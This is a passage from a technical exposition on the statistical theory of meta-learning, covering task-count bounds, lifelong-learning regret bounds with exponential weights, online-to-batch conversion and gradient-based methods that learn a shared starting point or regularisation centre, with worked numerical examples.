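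With W = dk, the sufficient number of tasks is of order W, as in Baxter's bound, divided by R², where R is the signal strength. Magen and Vardi also write this as k divided by the squared signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio is R/√d, so the number of tasks stays constant as d grows only if R grows like √d. With fewer tasks, the guarantee weakens gradually, without a threshold. Using a quarter of the sufficient number halves the exponent in the error bound.

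In the experiments, with d = 500, k = 30 and 20,000 training tasks of 40 examples each, the network performed nearly as well as a method that knew the true subspace and better than two methods that did not. For R = 3 and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 1,700 tasks. But the theorem also requires d to be at least a constant times ln⁴(n/δ), which is about 28,000 for n = 20,000 and δ = 0.05 even if the constant is 1. The experiments used a much smaller d, so the proof does not cover the setting in which the network performed well.

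Magen and Vardi did not vary the number of tasks in these experiments, so the predicted dependence on dk/R² remains untested. Like Baxter, they also leave open the minimum number of tasks needed. Training and test tasks come from the same subspace, with the same distribution of directions. The theorem allows the strengths R and R′ to differ, which is a limited departure from a common environment, but they are equal in the experiments.

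### Two results from 2026

The theorem in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* lets the number of tasks grow as slowly as a power of ln s, where s is the number of examples per training task. More exactly, it needs n to be at least of order

$$(\ln s)^{1+\nu\gamma}.$$

In this formula, ν describes how rare the rarest kinds of task are, and γ is the exponent from the earlier error rate. The theorem requires the training tasks to match every task in the environment to an accuracy of $(\ln s)^{-\gamma}$, measured by how easily each can be learned. A random task comes that close to a given one with probability at least of order $(\ln s)^{-\nu\gamma}$. The remaining factor of ln s accounts for the choice among representations and the failure probability. With ν = γ = 1, raising s from a thousand to a million only quadruples the required number of tasks.

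This explains how a data set can keep improving a representation while its number of tasks hardly grows. In the paper's experiments, a penalty on complexity improves existing meta-learning methods, but the experiments do not test the formula for n. Training and future tasks come from the same set, and the theorem does not specify the constant.

In *Learning to Infer*, the user chooses a statistical model and a distribution over its parameters, and a computer simulates as many tasks as needed. Each task is a data set of m observations together with the parameter that generated it. A network learns to estimate the parameter directly from the data set, so it too learns in context.

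The number of tasks needed depends on the network's architecture. If the network treats m observations of d numbers each as one input of length md, general approximation theory allows the number of weights to grow exponentially in md, and the number of tasks may grow in the same way. The proposed network instead processes every observation with the same components, averages the results and refines its estimate in several rounds. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the number of tasks that suffices then grows only polynomially in m, and nearly linearly if the model satisfies additional smoothness conditions.

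The simulated tasks are i.i.d. by construction, but the data set a user analyses comes from one fixed, unknown distribution rather than from the simulator. The theory for parameter estimation assumes that the chosen model contains this distribution. In the experiments, the network had a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood in logistic regression with small samples. This result supports the method but is not a measurement of the predicted growth in the number of tasks.

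### Levels of a video game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games for reinforcement learning, where a learner chooses actions to earn rewards. A program generates each level from a random seed. To vary the number of tasks, they trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels outside the training set.

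Agents overfitted to small sets of training levels in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. Training and test levels came from the same generator, so the i.i.d. assumption is about as accurate as it can be in practice. Each agent used one fixed policy on all levels, which makes the experiment closer to the single-predictor problem of Dwork and colleagues than to Baxter's, where the learner fits a new head to each task.

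Uniform convergence correctly predicts that the gap closes as the number of levels grows, but a bound based on the number of network weights would require far more than 10,000 levels. It also does not explain why, in many games, the *training* score rose with the number of levels once there were enough of them. If the learner always finds the best fit to its training data, as the theory assumes, adding tasks can only make a good fit harder to achieve. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which a varied set of levels includes easier ones that help the agent learn the harder ones.

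## Tasks that arrive one at a time: from regret to a guarantee on new tasks

Most of the learners described so far choose a representation after receiving all n training sets, but a lifelong learner must commit to one before it sees the next task. The theory of lifelong learners starts with no assumed distribution over tasks and compares the learner's losses on any sequence of tasks with those of the best fixed representation in hindsight. If the tasks are also drawn independently from an environment, a short argument turns this comparison into a bound on transfer risk.

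### Regret within a task and across tasks

An online learner receives an input, makes a prediction, sees the correct output and incurs a loss before the next example arrives. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. If a learner makes 30 mistakes on 100 examples and the best fixed hypothesis would have made 22, its regret is 8 mistakes, or 0.08 per example.

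Alquier, Mai and Pontil (2016), in *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning*, extended this idea to a sequence of tasks. Number the tasks t = 1, …, n in order of arrival, and let each have m examples. For a representation f, let $L_t(f)$ be the average loss on task t of a learner that uses f throughout and adjusts only its head as the examples come in. The *within-task regret* of f is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(f)=L_t(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell\big(g(f(x_{tj})),y_{tj}\big).$$

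It measures what the learner loses by having to find the head during the task. The learner may use a different representation $f_t$ on each task, and its *compound regret* is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n L_t(f_t)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell\big(g(f(x_{tj})),y_{tj}\big).$$

Compound regret is the learner's average loss minus that of a competitor that knows the whole task sequence in advance. The competitor must use one representation for all tasks, but it may pick the best head for each. Suppose there are three tasks and two representations, A and B. With the best heads, A has losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, and B has losses of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The competitor picks A, which has an average loss of 0.167. A learner with losses of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.15 averages 0.25, so its compound regret is 0.083. The competitor's average would fall to 0.10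 if it were allowed to switch representations between tasks.

### Exponential weights over representations

The algorithm of Alquier and colleagues keeps a probability distribution $\pi_t$ over representations. It begins with a prior $\pi_1$, which is uniform if the set of representations is finite, and processes each task in three steps.

1. Draw a representation $f_t$ from $\pi_t$.
2. Run a within-task learner on task t with $f_t$, and suffer the loss $L_t(f_t)$.
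3. Calculate the loss $L_t(f)$ that each representation f would have had on this task, multiply the weight of f by $\exp(-\eta L_t(f))$, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The positive number η is a learning rate. This way of updating weights is called exponentially weighted aggregation, and it is a standard tool for combining several predictors. The within-task learner can be any online algorithm, and it can differ from task to task. The reweighting step takes a lot of computation because the learner has to rerun the task with every representation, including those it did not draw.

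Suppose there are 1,000 representations, η = 0.2, and one representation has a loss 0.1 lower than all the others on every task. Its weight starts at 0.001. Each task multiplies its weight relative to that of any other representation by exp(0.02), or about 1.02, so after about 345 tasks it holds half of the total weight. Until then the learner mostly draws inferior representations. Its total loss over the whole sequence is about 34.5 higher than if it had used the best one from the start.

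The random draw protects the learner against an opponent who picks tasks to defeat it, knowing the weights but not the outcome of the draw. If the learner chose between A and B by a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could always present a task on which the chosen representation has loss 1 and the other has loss 0. The learner's average loss would be 1, while the better of A and B would average at most 1/2.

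### The regret bound and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Alquier and colleagues has two assumptions. The losses $L_t(f)$ lie between 0 and C, and the within-task learner has a regret of at most β(f, m) with representation f. The expected average loss then satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,L_t(f_t)\le\inf_\rho\left\{\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}\left[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\inf_{g}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell\big(g(f(x_{tj})),y_{tj}\big)+\beta(f,m)\right]+\frac{\eta C^2}{8}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta n}\right\}.$$

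The expectation on the left is only over the learner's own random draws. The theorem does not require the tasks, or the examples within them, to be random, related or in any particular order.

On the right, ρ is any distribution over representations. The sum over tasks is the competitor's loss when it draws its representation from ρ, and β(f, m) is the added loss from learning the heads. The divergence from the prior plays the same role as in PAC-Bayes bounds, and dividing it by ηn spreads it over all the tasks. The term $\eta C^2/8$ is the added loss from reacting to single tasks, which grows with η because the weights follow each task's result too closely when η is large. A small η makes the learner slow to abandon bad representations.

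For a finite set of representations, the proof takes only a few lines. It follows the total unscaled weight,

$$S_t=\sum_f\pi_1(f)\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{u<t}L_u(f)\Big),$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as losses accumulate. Task t multiplies this total by the average of $\exp(-\eta L_t(f))$ over $\pi_t$. By the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, that average is at most $\exp(-\eta\,\mathbb{E}L_t(f_t)+\eta^2C^2/8)$. The total weight therefore falls quickly if the learner's expected loss is high. But it can never fall below the weight of a single representation f, which is $\pi_1(f)\exp(-\eta\sum_tL_t(f))$. Taking logarithms of the two bounds after n tasks and dividing by ηn gives

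$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}L_t(f_t)\le\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nL_t(f)+\frac{\ln(1/\pi_1(f))}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta C^2}{8}.$$

The within-task bound then replaces each $L_t(f)$ with the loss of the best head plus β(f, m). For infinite sets, the argument replaces the single representation with a formula that expresses the logarithm of the total weight as a minimum over distributions ρ.

With K representations and a uniform prior, ln(1/π₁(f)) is ln K. The best learning rate is $\eta=\frac2C\sqrt{2\ln K/n}$, and the last two terms add up to

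$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}.$$

For K = 1,000 and losses between 0 and 1, this *task-level excess* is 0.05 after about 1,380 tasks. The best learning rate is then 0.2, as in the example above, where the extra loss of 34.5 comes to 0.025 per task, half the bound. With a million representations, reaching the same excess takes about 2,760 tasks.

### The cost of learning each head

More tasks do not reduce the within-task term β, which depends on the loss and the heads. If the heads have parameter vectors of norm at most B, and the loss is convex and changes at a rate of at most L in the parameters, online gradient descent gives $\beta=BL\sqrt{2/m}$.

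A faster rate is possible for curved losses such as squared error. Suppose there are R heads, and all predictions and outputs lie between 0 and 1. A learner that keeps exponential weights over the heads and predicts with their weighted average has a within-task term of $\beta = 2\ln R/m$. For R = 1,000, reducing this term to 0.05 takes about 280 examples per task, compared with about 1,380 for a general convex loss, where $\beta=\sqrt{\ln R/(2m)}$. With the faster rate, the total excess for 1,380 tasks of 280 examples each is 0.1. Alquier and colleagues point out that Pentina and Lampert's earlier bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$.

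If the loss is convex in the prediction, the learner can avoid the random draw by running all representations and predicting with the average of their predictions, weighted by $\pi_t$. The same bound then holds with certainty for every sequence. For an infinite set, the learner can approximate this average with N draws from $\pi_t$, which adds at most $C\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)/(2N)}$ to the average loss with probability 1 − δ. For 1,380 tasks, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 2,050 draws per task to keep this addition to 0.05.

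Alquier and colleagues also treat tasks that arrive in sequence, each with all its examples at once, drawn independently from that task's distribution. The learner can then fit heads by minimising training error, but it must not reweight representations by training error alone, because a representation that allowed overfitting would look perfect, like the toy learner of the first section with its single example per task. The modified algorithm therefore adds to each representation's training error an allowance that bounds the gap between training and true error. For yes-or-no heads, this allowance shrinks like $\sqrt{v/m}$ up to logarithmic factors, where v is the VC dimension of the heads on top of the representation. The resulting bound has four times the allowance in place of β, and it still holds when an opponent chooses the task distributions.

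### What independent tasks add

A regret bound for an arbitrary sequence of tasks implies nothing about the next task, which could be anything. Suppose instead the tasks are independent draws from an environment Q, with m independent examples each.

For a fixed representation f, the head that predicts example j of a task has used only the j − 1 examples before it, so given the task, example j is independent of that head. The expected loss on example j is therefore the expected true error of a head trained on j − 1 examples. Averaging over j gives the expected loss when we draw a new task, run the within-task learner on m examples with representation f, randomly pick one of the m heads that made predictions, and test it on a fresh example. This is the transfer risk of f for a learner that picks its head this way, which we write as $R_Q(f)$.

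The same reasoning works one level up. The learner chooses $f_t$ using only tasks 1 to t − 1 and its own random numbers, so task t is a fresh draw from the environment as far as $f_t$ is concerned. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_t(f_t)\mid\text{tasks }1,\dots,t-1\text{ and }f_t\big]=R_Q(f_t).$$

The learner tests its current representation on each new task before training on that task, so the loss is an unbiased estimate of that representation's transfer risk. Averaging over $t$ shows that the learner's expected average loss equals the expected transfer risk of a representation picked uniformly at random from $f_1,\dots,f_n$. The regret bound limits the average loss, so it also limits this transfer risk. This kind of argument is called an *online-to-batch conversion*.

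The competitor's loss must also be replaced by a property of the environment. In the regret bound, the competitor picks the head with the lowest loss on each task's examples. In expectation, this loss is at most the true error of the best head, for the same reason that Baxter's training estimate is too low on average. The bias is a problem for Baxter because the learner uses the estimate to judge its own performance. Here the competitor's loss is on the right-hand side of an upper bound, so the bound still holds in expectation when the best head's true error replaces it.

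The result is Theorem 6.1 of Alquier and colleagues. Write $\mathrm{er}_Q(f)$ for the best-head error of f. If $\hat f$ is a past representation picked uniformly at random, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_Q(\hat f)\le\inf_\rho\left\{\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{er}_Q(f)+\beta(f,m)\big]+\frac{\eta C^2}{8}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta n}\right\}.$$

The expectation on the left is now over the tasks and examples as well as the random choices. For a finite set of K representations, the bound is the lowest value of $\mathrm{er}_Q(f)+\beta(f,m)$ among them, plus $C\sqrt{\ln K/(2n)}$. The figure of 1,380 tasks for 1,000 representations therefore holds for transfer risk as well as regret. It is lower than the 1,980 tasks calculated for a finite list of representations at the start of the discussion of Baxter's theorem, but that calculation also provided 95% confidence.

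In the toy environment with three examples per task, suppose an online learner follows the majority so far and guesses when there is a tie. Its expected errors on the three examples are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.48, which average 0.487. This running loss needs no correction for overfitting, but it is slightly above 0.47, the transfer risk of the majority rule with all three examples, because it includes predictions made with fewer examples.

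### Guarantees with high probability

Theorem 6.1 bounds an average over all the task sequences the learner might have met. Baxter's theorem gives a stronger kind of guarantee, which holds for all but a fraction δ of sequences. Alquier and colleagues only conjectured that a version of their result holds with this kind of guarantee.

The tool they had in mind comes from the theory of online learning for a single task. In *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004) used only elementary statistics to derive error bounds for independent examples from results on arbitrary sequences. They start with the difference between a hypothesis's true error and its loss on the next example. Given the earlier examples, this difference has mean zero, so the running sum of these differences is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.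 The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality bounds the probability that a martingale with bounded steps ends up far from zero.

With tasks in place of examples and losses between 0 and 1, the lemma that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nR_Q(f_t)\le\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nL_t(f_t)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can compute the right-hand side, and the number of representations does not appear in it. With 400 tasks and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.12, even if the representation has several hundred thousand parameters, as in Baxter and Bartlett's experiment with Japanese characters. A learner that met 400 randomly drawn characters one at a time could use its own running loss as a guarantee for the average of its past representations. The inequality does not promise that the running loss will be low, however. For that we need a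 regret bound, in which the size of the class matters.

Combining the two gives a high-probability version of the finite case. The lemma implies that the average transfer risk of the past representations, each averaged over its weights $\pi_t$, is close to the learner's average loss. The regret bound implies that this loss is close to that of the best representation on the same tasks. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the best representation's average loss over n independent tasks is close to its expected value. With 1,000 representations, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence overall, about 14,000 tasks are enough to keep the task-level excess to 0.05. Most of the increase from 1,380 comes from requiring this confidence. With a million representations, the number rises only to about 18,000.

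In 2018, *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* proved a high-probability bound on transfer risk for a meta-learner that learns linear features, uses ridge regression within each task, and outputs the average of all past representations. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, proved such a bound for any meta-learner with a regret bound, provided that the losses are convex and lie between 0 and 1. For a new task, their procedure randomly picks one of the meta-learner's past states, such as a starting point for gradient descent, and averages the successive parameters from training on that task.

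The bound in *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* has a confidence term of $\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, and the one in Khodak and colleagues' theorem is almost the same. With δ = 0.05, this term is 0.15 at 1,380 tasks and falls to 0.05 at about 11,800.

### Linear features and a simulation

For linear features, the set of representations is infinite, and a continuous prior gives no single one positive weight. Alquier and colleagues use a prior that draws each of k feature vectors uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. They compare the learner with a small neighbourhood of the best representation, in which every feature vector is within a distance c of its counterpart in the best representation.

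The choice of c involves a trade-off. The prior probability of the neighbourhood shrinks roughly like $c^{kd}$, so its divergence from the prior is at most kd(ln(1/c) + 3). This is where the number of parameters, W = kd, enters the bound. A larger neighbourhood costs less, but its members predict less well, by up to $B\Phi c$ for heads of length at most B and a loss of steepness at most Φ. With inputs of length at most 1, $c=1/\sqrt n$ and online gradient descent for the heads, the compound regret is in expectation at most

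$$\frac C4\sqrt{\frac{kd}{n}}\,(\ln n+7)+\frac{B\Phi}{\sqrt n}+B\Phi\sqrt{\frac{2k}{m}}.$$

For independent tasks, the same expression bounds the excess transfer risk. Up to logarithms, the sufficient number of tasks is of order W/ε², as in Baxter's theorem. In the earlier example of a linear map from 50 inputs to 20 features, with C = Φ = 1 and $B=\sqrt{50}$, reducing the terms in n to 0.05 takes about 15 million tasks. The Gaussian-average bound required about 52 million to reach the same value, but that figure was for a guarantee with 95% confidence.

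The term in m is less favourable. Keeping it to 0.05 takes 800,000 examples per task, compared with 50,000 for the Gaussian-average bound. Alquier and colleagues improve the term in m for a learner that knows in advance that the inputs spread evenly over all directions and can therefore choose a larger step size. This lowers the requirement to about 64,000 examples per task.

They also ran a small simulation with d = 5, k = 2 and 150 tasks of 100 examples each. Each task's head had independent random coefficients between −1 and 1, and the outputs contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To draw from $\pi_t$, the learner used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes small random changes to a representation and accepts or rejects each according to how well the changed representation performs. The benchmark was a learner that knew the true features from the start and had to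 learn only the heads. Its cumulative loss rose in steps, one at the start of each task. After a few tasks, the lifelong learner's cumulative loss grew at the same rate as the benchmark's, which means the lifelong learner had found the features.

The bound is far above this result. Even if losses were at most 1, its leading term would be 0.78 at 150 tasks, and reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 84,000 tasks. The simulation drew its tasks independently, with varied heads in a five-dimensional space, whereas the regret bound must hold for the worst possible sequence.

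With ten proposals per task, the learner slowed down as the sequence grew, because it had to rerun each proposal on every earlier task to judge it. A version with one proposal per task ran ten times faster and still found the features, though after more tasks. Alquier and colleagues had no theoretical justification for this faster version. Both versions must store all the data. Methods with small memory avoid this by updating the representation with one gradient step per task.

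### When an online learner inherits the guarantee

The conversion works for any online learner that meets five conditions, not only exponential weights. Each condition rules out a particular kind of failure.

The guarantee on new tasks assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one environment. Suppose instead that one task is drawn from Q and presented 1,000 times. Every task in the sequence has distribution Q, but the tasks are not independent. The learner's regret can be close to zero even if its representation is useless for every other task in the environment. Drift can cause the same problem. If the first 1,000 tasks depend only on colour and all later ones only on shape, a learner can have low regret on the first 1,000 and fail on the next. Guarantees for such sequences need other assumptions. For example, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm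 and Complexity Measure* (2025) lets an opponent choose the sequence, but assumes that all tasks have the same input distribution and that a single representation fits every task.

*Bounded losses.* A representation with a loss of zero on most tasks and a loss of 10,000 on one task in 10,000 has a transfer risk of 1. There is a 90% chance that a sequence of 1,000 tasks contains none of the bad ones, in which case the learner sees zero loss on every task. The theorem still holds with C = 10,000, but its task-level excess at 1,000 tasks is in the hundreds.

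*A representation fixed before the task begins.* A learner that adapts its representation during each task can have low average loss without learning a representation that helps on new tasks. In the earlier family, each task repeats one random yes-or-no question. Suppose there are a million possible questions, each task has 100 examples, and the representation is a list of answers. A learner that can edit its list during a task makes at most one mistake per task, so its average loss is at most 0.01. After 1,000 tasks, it knows at most 1,000 of the million answers, so if it keeps its list fixed on a new task, its expected error is about one half.

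*Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* (Denevi, Stamos and Pontil, 2020) shows this difference in a practical algorithm. The learner adjusts a vector that its linear predictors use as a common centre. Adjusting the vector after every example gives a better regret bound than adjusting it only between tasks. When the data are random, however, both versions yield a guarantee for the training tasks, but only the version that adjusts between tasks yields one for new tasks.

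*A regret bound within each task* connects the running loss with the loss of the best head. Suppose the within-task learner lacks such a bound because it ignores its input and always answers "no". All representations then have the same loss on every task, which gives exponential weights no basis for choosing among them. The conversion still holds, and the transfer risk still matches that of the best representation *with this learner*. But if half of all labels are "yes", that risk is one half, even when some representation has a best-head error of zero.

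The guarantee is for an averaged or randomly chosen output because the argument bounds the average transfer risk of $f_1,\dots,f_n$, and the last one can be bad even when the average is low. Suppose a learner has found a good representation but tries an untested one on tasks 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to task 1,024. These ten trials raise its average loss over the 1,024 tasks by at most 0.01. But if the sequence ends there, a user who keeps the last representation gets an untested one. The average also excludes the representation the learner would have used on task n + 1, since no task has tested it.

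A random choice avoids this problem and takes little memory. The learner keeps one saved representation and replaces it with $f_t$ with probability 1/t, which makes every past representation equally likely to be the final choice. But the chosen representation can still have a much higher risk than average. If the average transfer risk is 0.1, as many as one in five past representations could have a risk of 0.5.

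Averaging the representations themselves removes the dependence on luck but requires convexity. For example, the features b·x and −b·x are equally good, because a head can reverse the sign, but their average is zero for every input. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019) proves a bound for the averaged state when the within-task regret bound is a convex function of the state. This condition holds, for instance, when the state is a starting point and the regret bound grows with its squared distance from the task's solution.

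When the loss is not convex, the learner can instead test its past representations and select one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do this for hypotheses on a single task. They score each hypothesis by its average loss on the examples that came after it, add a penalty that is larger when fewer examples remain, and pick the hypothesis with the lowest total. The same method works for scoring representations on later tasks, but the learner has to store both the representations and the tasks.

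Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners usually keep the last state. In text-classification experiments, they compared the last parameters with the average parameters that the theory recommends, and found both about as accurate as MAML, a widely used gradient-based meta-learning method.

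## Gradient methods that discard each task after use

The exponential-weights learner of Alquier and colleagues reruns its candidates on every earlier task, so a sequence of 1,000 tasks with ten candidates each takes about five million reruns. Gradient methods instead keep a single current guess, adjust it slightly after each task and then delete that task's data. They work when the tasks share something they can improve in small steps, such as a starting point for training, a centre for regularisation or a matrix of linear features.

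### Starting close to the answer

Suppose a learner trains on the m examples of one task by online gradient descent. Its parameters start at $\theta_1=\varphi$. After example j, whose loss is $\ell_j$, it moves to $\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j-\eta g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of $\ell_j$ at $\theta_j$. For any fixed θ,

$$\|\theta_{j+1}-\theta\|^2=\|\theta_j-\theta\|^2-2\eta\,g_j\cdot(\theta_j-\theta)+\eta^2\|g_j\|^2.$$

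If the loss is convex, $g_j\cdot(\theta_j-\theta)$ is at least $\ell_j(\theta_j)-\ell_j(\theta)$, the learner's regret on that example. Adding up the m equations cancels all the squared distances except the first and the last. If no gradient is longer than L, this leaves

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\ell_j(\theta_j)-\ell_j(\theta)\big)\le\frac{\|\theta-\varphi\|^2}{2\eta m}+\frac{\eta L^2}{2}.$$

The best step size is $\eta=\|\theta-\varphi\|/(L\sqrt m)$, which makes the right-hand side $L\|\theta-\varphi\|/\sqrt m$. The bound on within-task regret is therefore proportional to the distance between the starting point and the task's best parameters.

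Suppose L = 1, m = 100, and every task's best parameter vector has length 1 but lies 0.1 from the mean of these vectors. A learner that starts at zero has a regret bound of 0.1 per example, and one that starts at the mean has a bound of 0.01. The learner that starts at zero would need 10,000 examples to reach 0.01.

### Learning the starting point

With the same step size for all tasks, the bound depends on the starting point $\varphi$ only through the average of $\|\theta_t-\varphi\|^2$, where $\theta_t$ is the best parameter vector for task $t$. Choosing $\varphi$ is therefore itself an online learning problem, in which the loss for task $t$ is $\|\theta_t-\varphi\|^2$. The best fixed choice is the mean of the $\theta_t$, which gives a regret bound of $LV/\sqrt m$, where $V^2$ is the average squared distance of the $\theta_t$ from their mean. Tasks are related in this sense when $V^2$ is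 small.

Khodak and colleagues analyse a learner that starts each task at the mean of the earlier optima. It can update the mean without storing those optima, by moving from $\varphi_t$ to

$$\varphi_{t+1}=\varphi_t+\frac1t(\theta_t-\varphi_t),$$

which is a gradient step on the squared distance. Their theorem holds for any sequence of tasks with convex losses and bounded gradients, if the learner can compute each task's optimum. Let D be the diameter of the whole parameter space and D\* the diameter of the smallest region that contains all the optima. For fixed L, the average regret per example is at most of order

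$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\left(D^*+\frac{D\ln n}{D^*n}\right).$$

The learner does not need to know D\*. It starts with a low guess and raises it whenever an optimum lies too far from the current starting point.

The term in n vanishes quickly. For independent tasks, the expected squared distance from the mean of n earlier optima to the next one is V²(1 + 1/n). In the example with V = 0.1, the typical distance is 0.141 after one task and 0.105 after ten, compared with 1 for a learner that starts at zero, so most of the benefit comes from the first task. Khodak and colleagues point out that starting each task at the previous task's optimum is worse than using the mean by only a constant factor. They also prove that, in three or more dimensions, an adversary can force an average regret of at least $LD^*/(4\sqrt m)$, however many tasks the learner has seen.

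This learner needs so few tasks because it has little to learn from them. Baxter's learner must find features with W parameters that work throughout an environment, whereas this one only has to find the neighbourhood of the optima, which can be roughly located from a single task.

To check whether real tasks have nearby optima, Khodak and colleagues built a collection of 812 text-classification tasks. Each task is to identify which of four Wikipedia pages a sentence comes from, using logistic regression on 50 numbers that summarise the sentence's words. With parameters restricted to a ball of radius 1, the optima of tasks with 32 examples per page fit inside a region of radius 0.32, so a good starting point can improve the worst-case bound about threefold. The learner set its step size from the measured spread of the optima, without tuning. Its accuracy on new tasks was slightly higher than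 first-order MAML's with at least eight examples and slightly lower with fewer than four.

Computing exact optima is often impractical, so Khodak and colleagues also analyse learners that move the starting point towards the last or average parameters from training. Their analysis requires the loss to rise at least quadratically with distance from the optimum. If the loss were nearly flat, the learner could reach a low loss far from the optimum, so it would learn little about where the optimum lies. The approximation adds a term of order $m^{-1/6}$ inside the brackets, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor $m^{-1/6}$ shrinks slowly, from 0.46 at 100 examples to 0.1 at a million.

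### A centre for regularisation

An older method shares a centre h instead of a starting point. On each task it minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell(w\cdot x_j,y_j)+\frac\lambda2\|w-h\|^2,$$

so the weight vector w moves away from h only as far as the data justify. The two methods are closely connected. If the losses are linear with gradients $g_j$, minimising $\sum_jg_j\cdot\theta+\|\theta-\varphi\|^2/(2\eta)$ gives $\theta=\varphi-\eta\sum_jg_j$, which is where gradient descent from φ ends up.

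*Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) combines the two. Its learner starts each task at h and takes one gradient step per example on the regularised loss. It then moves h a small step towards the task's final weights and discards the data. For new tasks it uses the average of the past values of h.

They assume linear predictors, a convex loss of steepness at most L, inputs of length at most 1 and i.i.d. tasks. Let $\bar w$ be the mean of the tasks' best weight vectors and V² their expected squared distance from it. The expected excess transfer risk, compared with the best weights for each task, is then at most

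$$2\sqrt2\,LV\sqrt{\frac{\ln m+1}{m}}+L\|\bar w\|\sqrt{\frac2n\left(1+\frac{4(\ln m+1)}{m}\right)}.$$

In the running example, the first term is 0.067. The bound for learning each task separately is 0.47, so the guarantee with a learned centre is better after about 15 tasks. Reducing the term in n to 0.05 takes about 970 tasks. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, although the length of $\bar w$ may grow with the dimension.

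The same bound holds with any other vector in place of $\bar w$, if V² is measured from that vector and the learner sets λ to match. With the zero vector, the bound matches the rate for separate learning up to a constant factor, so unrelated tasks do little harm to a well-tuned learner. However, tuning is difficult because the best λ depends on V, which the learner does not know. Denevi (2019), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, notes that the optimal settings also depend on future data, and in her experiments she chose them by testing a grid of values on separate tasks.

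Denevi, Stamos and colleagues (2019), in *Online-Within-Online Meta-Learning*, extended the approach to arbitrary task sequences and to shared features as well as centres. For a centre, the version in Denevi's thesis bounds the average regret by

$$L\left(V\sqrt{\frac{\ln m+1}{m}}+\|h\|\sqrt{\frac cn}\right)$$

for every h and every sequence, again with inputs of length at most 1. V² is now the average squared distance from h to the weights that fit each task's data best. The number c describes how concentrated the inputs are. It is the largest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^\top$ over a task's examples, averaged over tasks. If all inputs point in one direction, c can be 1. If they spread evenly over d directions and m is well above d, c is close to 1/d. A centre of length √d then needs no more tasks than a centre of length 1 with concentrated inputs. For i.i.d. tasks, almost the same expression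 bounds the excess transfer risk, with an extra factor of √2 in the first term.

Denevi tested this on simulated regression tasks with d = 30 and ten training examples each. The weight vectors varied around a mean of length 21.9, whose components were all 4. After up to 500 training tasks, the learner did far better on new tasks than one that learned each task separately, and came close to one that knew the true mean. The i.i.d. bound gives an excess absolute error of about 1.6 at 500 tasks, compared with 12.6 for separate learning. Always predicting zero has an excess error of more than 2, so only the bound with a learned centre is informative.

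### More tasks with the same few examples

All these bounds keep a term in m because they compare the learner with the best weights for each task. *Learning To Learn Around A Common Mean* (Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2018) instead compares it with the best centre. The within-task method is ridge regression around h. Its solution changes linearly with h, so the error on held-out examples is a quadratic function of h, and finding the best centre is an ordinary least-squares problem. For each task, the learner fits the weights to r examples, tests them on the other m − r and takes one gradient step on h.

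The analysis assumes i.i.d. linear tasks in which the mean weight vector $\bar w$ is the same for every input distribution. The variance of the weights is at most $\sigma_w^2$ in every direction, and that of the noise is at most σ². With r = 0, which gives the lowest bound, the expected excess transfer risk is at most

$$\frac{4K}{n+1}\left(\frac{\|h_0-\bar w\|^2}{\gamma}+d\Big(\sigma_w^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Big)\right),$$

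where $h_0$ is the initial centre, γ is the step size and K measures how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. The bound goes to zero as n grows, even if each task has only a few examples. It falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but it contains the dimension d.

Setting r = 0 means testing h on all the examples without adapting it first, which amounts to fitting one regression to the pooled data. This works because the same vector $\bar w$ is both the best fit to the pooled data and the best centre. The best fit and the best centre can differ when the weights depend on the inputs. In a simulation with two groups of tasks that had different inputs and different mean weights, the best r lay between the extremes.

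### A matrix of linear features

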